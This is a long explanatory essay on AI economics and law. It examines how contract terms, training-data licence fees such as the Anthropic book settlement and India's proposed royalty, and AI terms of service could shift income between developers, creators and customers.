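Followers of the philosopher John Rawls have had a similar debate. Rawls held that a society should first protect equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, and then arrange any economic inequalities so that they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. He applied these principles to the "basic structure", the main institutions that shape people's prospects in life. For a long time, most scholars believed that the basic structure included taxation but not private law, which covers contracts, property and compensation for injuries.

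Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana (2022), in *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law*, argue that private law belongs in Rawls's basic structure, and report that many scholars now agree. Those scholars disagree about what follows from this. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler considered a "weak" view, on which contract law may serve other aims as long as it does not make the worst-off any poorer. But the baseline for this comparison is unclear. If it is the contract law that would benefit the worst-off most, every other version makes them poorer, so the weak view would require contract law to do as much for them as possible.

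Even a firm Rawlsian could agree with Kaplow and Shavell, because combining efficient contract law with generous taxes might be best for the worst-off. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana reply that Kaplow and Shavell take existing property rights for granted. Their accident example compares two rules in a world where ownership is already settled. For AI, ownership is part of the dispute. Someone has to decide whether a developer may train a model on a book without permission, and either decision gives one side something valuable before any tax applies. Guttentag notes that this objection does not show which property rules would help the poor more than taxes.

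### The legal tools

American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, one that was grossly unfair when the parties made it. They usually look for both an unfair process, such as hidden terms or a lack of real choice, and an unfair result. The doctrine protects a customer who has already signed, but the seller can charge the next customer more.

European Union law goes further for consumers. A term that the consumer had no chance to negotiate is not binding if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. However, courts generally may not use this test to decide whether a clearly stated price is fair, even though the price matters most for people's incomes.

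A mandatory term applies whatever the contract says. Jimenez explains that under the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules that American states have adopted for business transactions, the parties can change most terms but cannot give up the duties of good faith, diligence, reasonableness and care. A legislature could add more specific rights, such as the compensation for outages in the example. Unless the legislature also controls the price, sellers can raise it to pass on at least some of the cost.

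A compulsory licence does set a price, because it lets someone use a protected work or invention without the owner's permission in return for a fee that the law or a public body determines. American musicians can use one to record their own version of a song that is already on sale. An owner who could never have negotiated with a large company may gain from the fee, while a big publisher may lose because it can no longer hold out for more.

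Collective bargaining lets employees negotiate as a group, so the employer cannot make them compete with each other. American law requires an employer to bargain in good faith with a recognised union, but not to reach an agreement. A wage agreement sets wages for as long as it lasts, but usually not the number of people the employer hires. Freelancers in the United States are in a weaker position, because agreeing on a common rate may break competition law.

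In *Deregulating Contracts*, Schwartz and Sepe (2026) would give businesses more freedom over terms that deal with damages, interpretation and changes to a contract. They begin with a 1985 case, *Lake River v. Carborundum*. Carborundum had promised to send Lake River at least 22,500 tons of a mineral for bagging, but sent only 12,000. The contract required it to pay for the missing tons, which came to $241,000. The court called this an illegal penalty because Lake River would receive the full price for those tons without the cost of bagging them. Schwartz and Sepe think the judge misunderstood an ordinary commercial bargain, in which the 22,500 tons were only a minimum.

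They also argue that large companies can usually get around such rules. A company that cannot collect a penalty might charge a large upfront fee and less for each ton. A small business may not know how to do this or be able to afford lawyers, so the rule constrains the weaker party most. AI companies sign similar contracts. For example, Anthropic has committed to pay for computing that it may not use.

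Schwartz and Sepe's argument is about experienced commercial parties and is less persuasive for consumers. It also concerns rules that leave the parties free to set the price. A company can respond to a ban on penalties by charging a higher fee, but it cannot legally adjust the price in this way when the law sets a minimum wage or fixes a licence fee. Guttentag cites a model by the economists David Lee and Emmanuel Saez in which a minimum wage can redistribute income more effectively than taxes and transfers.

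### When a term would move income in an AI market

Let *c* be what a term costs the seller for each customer, *k* the resulting rise in price and *v* the term's value to the customer. The customer gains *v* − *k* and the seller's owners lose *c* − *k*. Let *m* be the seller's profit on each customer above the return that it needs to keep investing. The term moves income from the owners to the customer, and keeps doing so, only if

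*v* > *k* and 0 < *c* − *k* ≤ *m*.

Suppose a required contract term costs the seller $10 per customer, raises the price by $3 and is worth $8 to the customer. The customer gains $5, the seller's owners lose $7, and $2 is wasted because the term costs more than it is worth. This can last if the seller made $15 per customer before the rule, but if it made only $5, it will eventually have to raise its price further, cut its service or leave the market.

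If the term protects a data owner or an employee, that person receives *v* even if the seller passes on the whole cost. The income then comes from the customers, who pay *k*, and not from the seller's owners.

The seller must therefore earn more than a competitive return, as Nvidia probably does. It is less clear that model developers do, since Barclays' figures show them keeping only 11 to 17 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run and train their models. A law that took 30 cents of each dollar might not stop a developer from selling its current model, but it would leave too little to train another. OpenAI's investors already cover its losses, and they would pay for a new contract term only as long as they still expected large profits later.

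Nvidia might bear some of the cost indirectly. If developers earned less, they could not bid as much for scarce chips, and the price might fall. But a chip maker with other eager customers would not need to cut its price.

For a contract rule to redistribute income, the seller must also be unable to recover the rule's cost by charging more or offering less. AI developers can usually recover it easily. They can raise the price per token, lower subscribers' usage limits, or answer with a cheaper model. A developer that has promised a fixed price for two years has fewer options, so a new law could take money from it until the contract ended. A developer could also leave a small country. If it made $50 million a year there and the law cost it $80 million a year, it would lose money by staying.

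Competition can prevent a firm from raising its price when its rivals do not, but it also tends to remove the extra profit that the law is meant to share. A monopolist has that profit, but it can raise its price to pass on to buyers part of any cost that grows with its sales.

A fixed charge avoids this problem. If the monopolist in the outage example owed $400 however many customers it had, its best price would still be $60, so its customers would bear none of the cost and its profit would fall from $1,600 to $1,200. A single payment for the right to use a set of data works this way, unlike a royalty on every answer. However, a fixed charge is hardest on small companies and could protect the monopolist from new rivals.

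Finally, the term must protect someone poorer than whoever bears its cost. Better terms for business customers may only move money from one group of shareholders to another. Some of the developers' owners are charities, such as the OpenAI Foundation, which with its 2025 stake would bear about a quarter of any cost that fell on OpenAI's owners. If a term protects authors and the developer passes the cost on to subscribers, someone on a low wage may end up paying a well-known author.

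Contract terms have the clearest advantage over taxes when the two sides live in different countries. A contract could require an American company to pay a data worker in Kenya more, without a treaty or a vote in Congress. But the company could hire someone elsewhere instead, unless the same term applied there or the worker's skills were hard to replace.

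## Licence fees for training data

The people a developer pays for training data are mostly not its customers, so they gain even if the developer raises its prices to cover the cost. The developer can negotiate a licence beforehand, or pay after a lawsuit for work it has already copied. A government can also impose a compulsory licence at a set fee. The price and the share that reaches the writers both vary greatly between these arrangements.

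### What publishers have sold

For *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 data deals from public sources. News accounted for 26 of them, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Only 16 of the deals had a public price, and those prices totalled $677.3 million.

OpenAI's contract with News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, makes up a large part of that total. It pays about $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year if the payments are equal. That was about 1.4% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024, when they signed, but it is only a little over 0.1% now that revenue is running at about $40 billion a year. A royalty fixed at 1.4% of revenue would now bring News Corp about $570 million a year. News Corp avoided the risk that OpenAI would fail, but it also gave up nearly all the benefit of OpenAI's growth. The contract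 also lets OpenAI show News Corp's articles in its answers, so the payment isn't only for training data.

The Associated Press agreed to a flat fee for two years and did not disclose the amount. The publishers Axel Springer and Dotdash Meredith signed similar deals. Jia and colleagues found no public sign that any of these contracts pay more if the developer retrains its model or earns more from it.

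A collection of 73 deals contains little evidence of money reaching individuals. Only six deals mentioned a share for the people who created the data, and only one of those six disclosed the amount, which was $2,500. A newspaper usually owns what its staff write, so a reporter has no automatic claim on the fee. Some private contracts may be more generous, since the collection leans towards large, publicly announced American deals.

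Reddit, a discussion site whose users write nearly everything on it, receives $60 million a year in licence fees from Google and pays those users nothing. If Reddit shared all of it equally, the roughly 73 million people who used the site each day in late 2023 would each get about 82 cents a year. The users have a reasonable complaint about fairness, but sharing the fees would hardly change anyone's income.

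### Why the money stops with the aggregator

Jia and colleagues call companies such as Reddit aggregators, because they collect other people's work and sell it in bulk. They blame the creators' small share partly on lost provenance. The record of who made a file and on what terms it may be used often disappears when someone copies the file into a dataset, so a developer that wanted to pay royalties might not know whom to pay. They cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information and more than half of the licences given were wrong.

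Creators also have little bargaining power. Website owners ask users to accept broad terms with a click, then negotiate with developers for their own benefit. A news publisher can withhold future articles, but one forum user who stops posting makes no difference to a developer.

The last problem is price discovery, the process by which buyers and sellers learn what something is worth. A lump sum agreed before training cannot reflect how useful the data turns out to be. It also gives the seller no reason to keep good records afterwards, which makes the data's origins harder to trace and further weakens creators in the next negotiation.

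Jia and colleagues propose a marketplace that tests data on small models, predicts how much the data would improve a large one, and records where the data came from. Creators would sell in groups and divide the proceeds according to what each had contributed. Nobody has built the system, and tracing how one person's data influences a large model remains a research problem.

They also argue that the present arrangement is unsustainable because unpaid creators will stop supplying as much good data. This is plausible for professional journalism, which someone has to fund. It is less convincing for forums and Wikipedia, whose volunteers wrote without pay long before their writing was used to train models.

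### The $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books

The largest known payment for books came from a lawsuit. In 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies from two online libraries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*. The case depended on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but refused to excuse the pirated copies, according to Record of Record's summary.

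Anthropic therefore faced a trial over piracy. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, which put the company's theoretical liability above $70 billion, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is still more than twice the total of all the disclosed prices Jia and colleagues found.

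The terms confirm that Anthropic paid mainly for the piracy. Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded. It also told the court that neither library was in the training data of any model it had released commercially, according to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). News reports were often unclear about this. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), for example, described the payment as compensation for using the pirated copies to train Claude.

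Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that bought its books would owe the authors nothing beyond the shop price. At $20 a copy, one copy of every book in the settlement would cost less than $10 million, under 1% of what Anthropic agreed to pay. The settlement is therefore a poor guide to the price of a training licence. The Next Web's *Bloomsbury among publishers in line for payout from Anthropic’s $1.5bn copyright settlement* notes that the Anthropic ruling does not bind other courts. They may still decide that training itself requires payment.

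In return for the money, authors and publishers gave up their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books, up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over anything Claude writes and anything Anthropic does later. Owners of unlisted books gave up no claims.

### How the settlement money was divided

The settlement covers 482,460 books, and owners claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3%. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case and approved the settlement in July 2026, cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to $101.6 million. After expenses, an administrative reserve and $15,000 for each of the three named authors, Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives the calculation as

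($1,500 million − $122.5 million) ÷ 440,490 = $3,127 per book.

A self-published author keeps the whole payment for a book. For most other books still under contract, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default, so the author gets about $1,564. For educational books, the publishing contract sets the percentages. Bloomsbury, the British publisher of the Harry Potter books, has 14,087 titles on the list. Its half would come to about $22 million if owners claimed every title and split each payment equally.

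The first instalment was $2,203.56 per book, about 70% of the award. The official site, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, scheduled it for the week of November 23, 2026, and *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that authors had started to receive it. A second payment of roughly $930 depends on Anthropic paying the last $450 million it owes. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reported that this money was due in September 2027, but Anthropic's share sale brought the deadline forward to within 30 days.

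In *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026), some authors called the settlement small compensation for a continuing threat to their work. About 100 authors and publishers left the settlement and sued separately. Many more were ineligible. According to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a book qualified only if it had an ISBN or an Amazon identification number (ASIN) and was registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded it. The settlement lists only about one book for every 15 pirated copies, though some of the copies were duplicates. Authors got nothing for books their publisher forgot to register, while the same publisher could collect half of the award on the books it had registered.

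### India's proposal for a compulsory licence

A committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) wants creators to be paid without waiting for lawsuits. Technology companies told the committee that the law should permit training, and the creative industries unanimously asked for voluntary licences. The committee rejected both proposals. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) argues that free use would leave creators unable to seek payment, and that long licence negotiations would hold back start-ups.

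The committee also considered letting owners opt out. It thought this would mostly help large companies, since individuals might not know about the right and could not easily check whether developers respected it. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and preferred an opt-out. Takshashila (2026), an Indian policy institute, took a similar view and recommended commercial licences for data that isn't publicly accessible.

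Under the committee's plan, developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, and copyright owners could not refuse. In exchange, developers would pay a percentage of the revenue from their AI systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it. According to IP Helpdesk (2025), a European Commission advice service, the percentage would apply to global gross revenue, and developers would owe it only once they commercialised their systems. *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, by the law firm BananaIP, explains that developers that had already trained on copyrighted work would also owe royalties for that training.

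A non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the money. It would have one member organisation for each class of work, such as music or books, and those organisations would pay the individual owners. Creators would have to register their works but would not have to join an organisation.

The plan has stalled. The committee promised a second paper, on who owns AI output, by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court issued the first Indian decision on whether training infringes copyright, in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, called the outcome a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. If Indian courts end up allowing training without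 permission, creators will need a new law to get any royalty.

Spain's government proposed a milder version in late 2024. Its draft decree would have let a collecting society license the works of people who had never joined it, unless they opted out. Authors objected, and the government withdrew the draft a few weeks later. SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026), a post on an Indian legal blog, cites the failure of similar models as one reason to doubt India's plan.

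A bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would keep copyright owners' right to refuse AI training on their work and require developers to pay for any protected work they use. Owners could negotiate alone or as a group, and the payment would depend partly on the developer's size. The bill would give creators more control than India's plan, but each developer would have to reach many more agreements.

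### What a 2% royalty would pay

The Indian committee has left the rate open, so suppose it is 2%. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion over a year at that pace:

0.02 × $68 billion = $1.36 billion a year.

This is almost exactly what the book settlement leaves for authors and publishers after costs, but it would be paid every year. OpenAI would owe about $800 million a year despite its losses.

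The settlement's administrator sent notices to nearly 595,000 possible owners. If they were the only recipients, each would get about $2,300 a year from Anthropic's royalty. But a licence for all copyrighted work would also have to cover photographers, musicians, programmers and journalists, so the table assumes 10 million recipients. The proportions of material are invented, because developers don't publish how much they take from each owner.

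| Recipients | Number | Share of material used | Each receives, equal division | Each receives, by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large catalogue owners | 1,000 | 50% | $136 | $680,000 |
| Established professionals | 99,000 | 30% | $136 | $4,121 |
| Everyone else | 9.9 million | 20% | $136 | $27 |

Payment by use gives half of the money to one in every 10,000 recipients. The book settlement's flat rate per work also favours owners of large catalogues, though it ignores the length and popularity of each book. Only an equal payment per person clearly favours small creators, and it would be hard to protect from abuse. Anyone could register one photograph and collect as much as a novelist, and if another 10 million people did so, everyone's payment would halve.

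Small payments are also expensive to make. The administrative reserve in the book settlement is about $41 for each claimed book, more than most recipients in the last column would get. A permanent body could spread the cost of registration over many years, but it would still have to find recipients and settle disputes. Paying by use would require the provenance records that Jia and colleagues found missing. The Indian plan includes a form for developers to describe their training data, but the committee warned that full disclosure could be too burdensome.

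Because India's royalty is based on global revenue, other countries that copied it at the same rate would each take another 2% of the same sales. On Barclays' figures, developers keep 11 to 17 cents of each dollar after paying to train and run their models, so six to nine countries charging 2% would take all of it. A royalty on sales within each country would avoid this, but India would then collect much less.

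### Whether fees protect the richest developers

Creative First, a campaign site for the creative industries, argues that India's fees would smother AI start-ups. This objection applies more strongly to negotiated licences. A contract at News Corp's price of $50 million a year would take half the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million, while a 2% royalty would cost it $2 million. Under the Indian plan, a start-up with nothing to sell yet would owe no royalty and would get the same access to data as OpenAI, without paying lawyers to negotiate with hundreds of publishers.

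Lawsuits are worse for newcomers. Anthropic can pay $1.5 billion from its ordinary business, but a claim of that size would bankrupt most young companies. Retrospective royalties raise a similar problem if a developer has already spent the revenue on computing.

AI revenue is also easier to measure at some companies than others. Anthropic sells little besides its models, whereas Google shows AI answers beside search advertisements and could dispute how much of the income comes from AI. A developer that gives away an open-weight model may have no revenue from it, and the companies that earn money by hosting the model would owe the royalty only if the law also covered them.

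Established developers might want stricter rules. Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* points out that AI companies, like authors, sell text that others can copy. Its hypothetical example is an American developer about to lose $5 billion in contracts to a rival that has trained a cheaper model on its output. New rules would cost the developer $2 billion for past data and $1 billion for the next year's, but would also stop the rival, leaving the developer $2 billion better off.

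That calculation works only if the rules save at least $3 billion of the $5 billion in contracts. It also assumes that the rival obeys them, which is doubtful if it operates abroad. The example partly supports the critics, since the rules would deprive newcomers of free data and a cheap way to catch up. A royalty that applied only above a certain revenue, or rose with revenue as the windfall function does with profit, would at least spare newcomers the fee.

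### What one work is worth to a model

A developer could delete almost any single book from its training data without harming the model. Critics of licence fees conclude that a book's fair price is close to zero, but their conclusion depends on valuing each book separately.

Suppose that 1,000 publishers own equally useful collections, and that a model trained on any 600 or more of them is worth $10 million, while a model trained on fewer is worth nothing. If the developer has all 1,000, removing any one would not reduce the model's value, so each collection has a marginal value of zero, even though removing all of them would make the model worthless.

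The Shapley value, which Jia and colleagues suggest for dividing payments within a group of sellers, avoids this result. It averages what each collection adds over every order in which the developer could have acquired them. Whichever collection comes 600th adds the whole $10 million, and each has one chance in 1,000 of being in that position. Each collection is therefore worth

$10 million ÷ 1,000 = $10,000.

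A publisher might not be able to charge the $10,000 that this way of dividing the money gives it, because the developer needs only 600 sellers and can let them undercut one another. But if 401 publishers refuse together, the developer is left with 599 and has to negotiate. A low marginal value is therefore a good reason for creators to bargain as a group, though doing so might break competition law. A compulsory licence has much the same effect because no seller can undercut the official rate.

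Some data does have value on its own. A model cannot learn this morning's news from last year's newspapers, which may be why news publishers have signed so many deals. The owner of an ordinary old novel is in a much weaker position. Jia and colleagues concede that even in their marketplace, prices for data with many substitutes could fall towards zero. They expect developers to keep needing human work because models trained repeatedly on synthetic data can deteriorate. But developers may need much less of that human work.

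### People with nothing to license

Most people whose words and pictures help train models could not earn a living by licensing that work. Someone who posts on a forum often keeps the copyright but has already given the website permission to reuse the post. Copyright does not cover facts or ideas, so a nurse who explains a procedure online has no claim over a model that learned the procedure from her. People who write for Wikipedia have chosen to let anyone reuse their work, usually on condition that they get credit.

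Paying for data could also make less of it freely available. The Data Leverage Newsletter warns that stricter rules would bring more knowledge under market control and recommends protecting people's ability to publish openly. Without that protection, a researcher at a small university might lose access to material that a large company could afford.

Licence fees also go to copyright holders, who are not necessarily the people who lose work to automation. A novelist may receive a fee without losing any readers. A call-centre worker whose recorded conversations helped train an AI replacement normally has no rights in the recordings, so the employer would collect any licence fee as well as saving the wage.

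## The terms on which AI models are sold to customers

A developer that pays publishers for data may get similar material free from its own customers, who paste in reports and upload photographs. The terms of sale govern whether the developer can reuse that material, what customers pay, and what they can recover if something goes wrong. Businesses generally get better terms than individuals.

### A business contract, clause by clause

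Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the version it used in November 2026, cover companies that reach its models through the API.

Anthropic's customers pay its posted rates unless they have agreed on others. Anthropic may raise the posted rates by any amount, normally on 30 days' notice, although the clause could also mean that an increase applies as soon as the customer is told of it. Courts often interpret unclear terms against whoever wrote the contract, but under another clause neither side counts as the drafter. Customers can leave at any time, but this limits price rises only if switching is easy. Large customers can protect themselves by negotiating. Under a May 2025 OpenAI agreement for businesses, changes to posted prices took effect after 14 days, but a customer with its own order form paid the fees listed in it.

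**Taxes.** Some governments require local companies to withhold tax when they pay a foreign supplier. Anthropic's terms then require the customer to pay extra, so that Anthropic still receives the full fee. With a 10% withholding tax, the customer pays $111.11 on a $100 bill, and the government takes $11.11 of it. A country that tried to tax Anthropic's income in this way would collect the money from its own businesses, at least until Anthropic lowered its prices there.

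**Outputs and data.** The customer owns what the model produces, and Anthropic may not train models on the customer's inputs or outputs. A law firm can therefore sell a document that Claude drafted without paying Anthropic a share of the proceeds, and the firm's files will not be used to improve a model that its rivals also use.

**Competing products.** Anthropic's customers may not use the service to build a competing product, train a competing model or, without approval, resell access. Since Anthropic sells its own coding tools, a literal reading of the clause could cover a customer that runs a coding assistant on the API. Anthropic has little reason to cut off a customer that pays well, but the clause gives it more leverage if the customer becomes a serious rival. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was narrower, banning only the use of outputs to develop competing models, with an exception for some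 models that sort data for a customer's own use.

Anthropic takes on a large legal risk from its customers through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. If a third party claims that a customer's paid use of Claude infringes its intellectual property, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment. This includes claims about training data. The indemnity does not cover claims that arise from the customer's changes to the output, or infringement the customer should have known about. The customer in turn covers claims about the material it submits.

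**Other losses.** Apart from the indemnities, neither side owes the other more than the fees for the previous 12 months, and neither owes anything for lost profits. If an online shop pays Anthropic $6,000 a year and loses $200,000 in sales during an outage, it recovers nothing for those sales. The same cap applies to both sides, but a service failure is likely to cost the customer more than the customer could cost Anthropic.

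**Arbitration.** Most disputes go to a single private arbitrator in San Francisco or, for European customers, Dublin. Customers give up the right to sue as a group. If a hundred companies have the same $5,000 complaint, each must pay for a separate case, so most will probably drop it.

Anthropic can change the terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively, while a customer needs Anthropic's signature to change them. Customers can therefore rely on the favourable clauses on data and indemnity for only about a month at a time. Anthropic can also suspend access if it reasonably believes that serving the customer would materially raise its costs. This could weaken any law that tried to redistribute income in a way that made customers more expensive to serve.

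### What individuals agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual ChatGPT users outside Europe. These users own their outputs, as businesses do, but OpenAI may train on their conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI must give subscribers 30 days' notice of a price increase, which can take effect only at their next renewal. This protects them slightly better than Anthropic's clause protects API customers. Users can reject arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. If they win a case, they can recover at most the greater of $100 and what they paid over 12 months.

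In its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, OpenAI promises to defend API customers and organisations on the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans against copyright claims. It makes no such promise to individuals or to customers on ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller teams. The customers least able to afford a lawsuit therefore have the least protection. However, only businesses and organisations have to cover OpenAI's legal losses, so individuals do not have to pay for its defence.

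Many smaller providers require more of their users. Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the terms of 86 products in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*. They combined a venture-capital firm's list of the 50 most visited AI websites with a law firm's list of products that interested its clients, then removed products that relied on private contracts or raised different copyright questions. Their assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025. At least two assistants read each set and recorded which clauses it contained, and Newman and Sawicki resolved any disagreements.

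| Clause | Products out of 86 |
|---|---|
| User licenses submitted material to the provider | 73 |
| The licence is expressly royalty-free | 51 |
| User must cover the provider's legal losses | 75 |
| Provider covers some copyright claims against the user | 2 |
| Arbitration | 47 |
| No class actions | 44 |
| Fixed sum or cap for damages | 72 |
| Provider alone may change the terms | 76 |

The licences often allow much more than the service requires. Only five of the 73 restrict the provider to using the material to serve the person who submitted it, while 22 allow any business purpose and ten set no limit. Newman and Sawicki imagine a photographer who uploads a portrait to the image generator Midjourney for editing. Under its terms, Midjourney could let other users rework the original portrait, or sell copies of it for almost nothing. The photographer would still own the copyright but could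 lose most of the income from it.

Some products take more rights from users who do not pay, including those who cannot afford a subscription. Leonardo, another image generator, lets paying users keep the copyright in their outputs but claims the copyright in free users' outputs. The video editor Veed can use free users' material for any business purpose, but paying users' material only to run the service.

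Those rights are probably worth little to most people, as an equal share of Reddit's licence fees would be. The missing indemnity could matter much more, because copyright damages could ruin an individual. A user cannot easily tell whether a generated picture resembles a protected one, and copyright law can hold a person liable for copying by accident. In 60 of the 86 products, simply using the service can oblige the user to cover the provider's losses.

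Some of the findings are good for users. The terms of 57 products leave the copyright in outputs with the user and only four claim it outright for the provider, though Newman and Sawicki had feared that providers would claim it. Arbitration clauses are also less common than in an earlier study of online terms in other industries, where 66% of companies used them. Of the 47 products whose terms require arbitration, 31 still allow cases in small-claims courts. Clauses about the cost of a dispute usually split it between the two sides, and only one product's terms expressly make the user pay it.

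The study gives every contract equal weight, so a little-known website counts as much as ChatGPT, and it does not measure how often providers use their rights. But even a clause that no court would enforce can deter a user from complaining, so Newman and Sawicki want legislators to void the worst one-sided terms and also penalise companies that use many of them. *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework*, a summary from Equitable Growth, the research centre that helped to fund the study, adds that firms should be liable for copyright infringement.

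That change would raise providers' costs, which they could recover by raising prices. If one user in 100,000 faced a $100,000 claim each year, covering everyone would cost $1 per user a year. Most people would hardly notice that amount, and the coverage would save the user facing the claim from ruin. Providers can also reduce the number of claims by improving their filters, which users cannot do.

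### Who keeps what a model learns

In *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay for the *Texas Law Review*, McCabe argues that AI vendors use contracts to gain much the same control over what a model learns as ownership would give them. Copyright law leaves what a model learns without an owner because that learning is more like a method than a text. Copyright protects the wording of a bookkeeping manual, for example, but not the method it describes.

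Several contract terms together keep the model and its improvements under the vendor's control. The vendor sells a service, so the customer never receives the model itself. The contract gives the customer only the text or pictures the model returns and reserves all other rights for the vendor. Many contracts also assign all improvements to the vendor, regardless of whose data made them possible. The vendor forbids customers to copy the model or train a rival on its outputs, which prevents them from transferring what it has learned to another system.

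McCabe gives the example of a bank that licenses a fraud-detection system. The bank supplies its transaction records and marks the fraudulent ones, and the system becomes much better at spotting fraud. When the contract ends, the vendor sells the improved system to the bank's competitors. The bank would have to start again if it switched vendors, so it may accept higher prices to stay.

McCabe argues that a bank cannot bargain properly over what the model has learned, because it cannot see what that is or estimate its value. This answers a possible defense of such contracts, that a bank has lawyers and could have asked for different terms, or for a discount in return for its data. McCabe wants judges to look harder at these contracts, but would not void them. Judges would ask whether the customer could observe and value what it gave up, and whether enforcing the clause would create a monopoly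 over knowledge that copyright law deliberately leaves free.

The bank can refuse to let the vendor have the learning, even if it does not know what the learning is worth. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid the company to train on customers' material, and OpenAI's 2025 business agreement required the customer's consent. For customers of the largest developers, McCabe's account therefore fits the bans on competing models better than it fits the collection of data. The account applies more fully to consumers, whose conversations OpenAI can use by default, and to specialised vendors like the one in the example.

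If the bank controlled what the system learned, the gains would not necessarily spread further. The bank's shareholders would benefit, but customers of other banks would lose better protection against fraud. The people whose transactions trained the system would have no claim under either arrangement. A rule that let business customers such as the bank take what the system learned to a competing vendor would do more for the public, because vendors would then have to compete on price.

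### Why providers write such terms

Providers need some of these clauses. A model that runs on a company's servers usually has to copy a user's photograph to edit it, and copying without permission can infringe copyright. Courts would probably find that the user gave permission by uploading the photograph, but an explicit licence removes the doubt. This does not justify a licence to use the photograph for whatever business purpose the provider chooses. Anthropic provides its service while disclaiming any rights to its business customers' material.

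Caps on liability keep prices down. A provider that charges $20 a month cannot insure every subscriber against any loss a wrong answer might cause. A subscriber who uses the model to write birthday greetings would not want to pay for that insurance. The case for a cap is weaker for copyright claims, since the provider chose the training data and designed the filters.

A developer that spends billions of dollars on training also has reason to stop customers from using its model's answers to train a cheap imitation, because fewer developers would pay to develop original models if imitation were free. But the ban also protects the developer's prices long after it has recovered its costs. A developer has reason to reserve the right to change its terms too, because models and laws change quickly and it cannot negotiate separately with hundreds of millions of users. It could still let subscribers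 keep their old terms until the end of a paid period, as OpenAI does with subscription prices.

### Which rules apply to AI models now

Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has regulated terms in contracts between businesses that concern access to data, the use of data and liability for breaking data-related duties. An unfair term of this kind does not bind a business that tried to negotiate it and failed, so a customer that simply clicked "agree" may not be protected.

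The Act always treats a term as unfair if it limits liability for gross negligence. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had an express exception for gross negligence. Anthropic's liability cap does not, although it applies only as far as the law allows. The Act also presumes a term unfair if it stops a business from making adequate use of data it generated under the contract. A European company might use this rule to challenge a ban on training models with its outputs, but it would have to persuade a court that the company, rather than the model, had generated them. The Act's rules on unfair terms, like the EU's consumer rules, do not cover the price itself, so they can improve a customer's bargaining position but not directly cut its bill.

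The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes further duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates. A gatekeeper's app store, search engine or social network must give businesses access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The Act does not list AI models as a separate category, so these duties apply to a model only if it is part of a service that the Act does list. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers. Designation would bar the two companies from using business customers' private data to compete with those customers, which is close to McCabe's concern. The duty to offer fair access would still not apply, because it does not cover cloud services.

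Competition law applies to AI companies as it does to others. In the EU, a dominant company may not charge unfair prices or impose unfair conditions. American law generally lets a lawful monopolist charge what it likes, and rarely forces it to deal with a rival. These laws are of little use against a model developer while several developers compete for the same customers, but they would matter more if only one or two remained.

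Direct control of AI prices remains a proposal. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have suggested applying rules from the railway, telephone and electricity industries to AI, including a duty to serve customers without discrimination. Utility regulators often set prices too, usually by estimating the company's costs and adding a reasonable return. For AI, those costs would have to include training, or the price would leave no money to develop the next model. A developer could still get around a fixed price per token by offering a weaker model at the same price.

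### Cheaper access for poorer users and countries

Developers already charge some people less without any law requiring it. OpenAI offers a free version of ChatGPT, and in August 2025 it introduced a cheaper plan in India, ChatGPT Go, for 399 rupees (under $5) a month. A developer can profit from such discounts if they attract people who would otherwise pay nothing.

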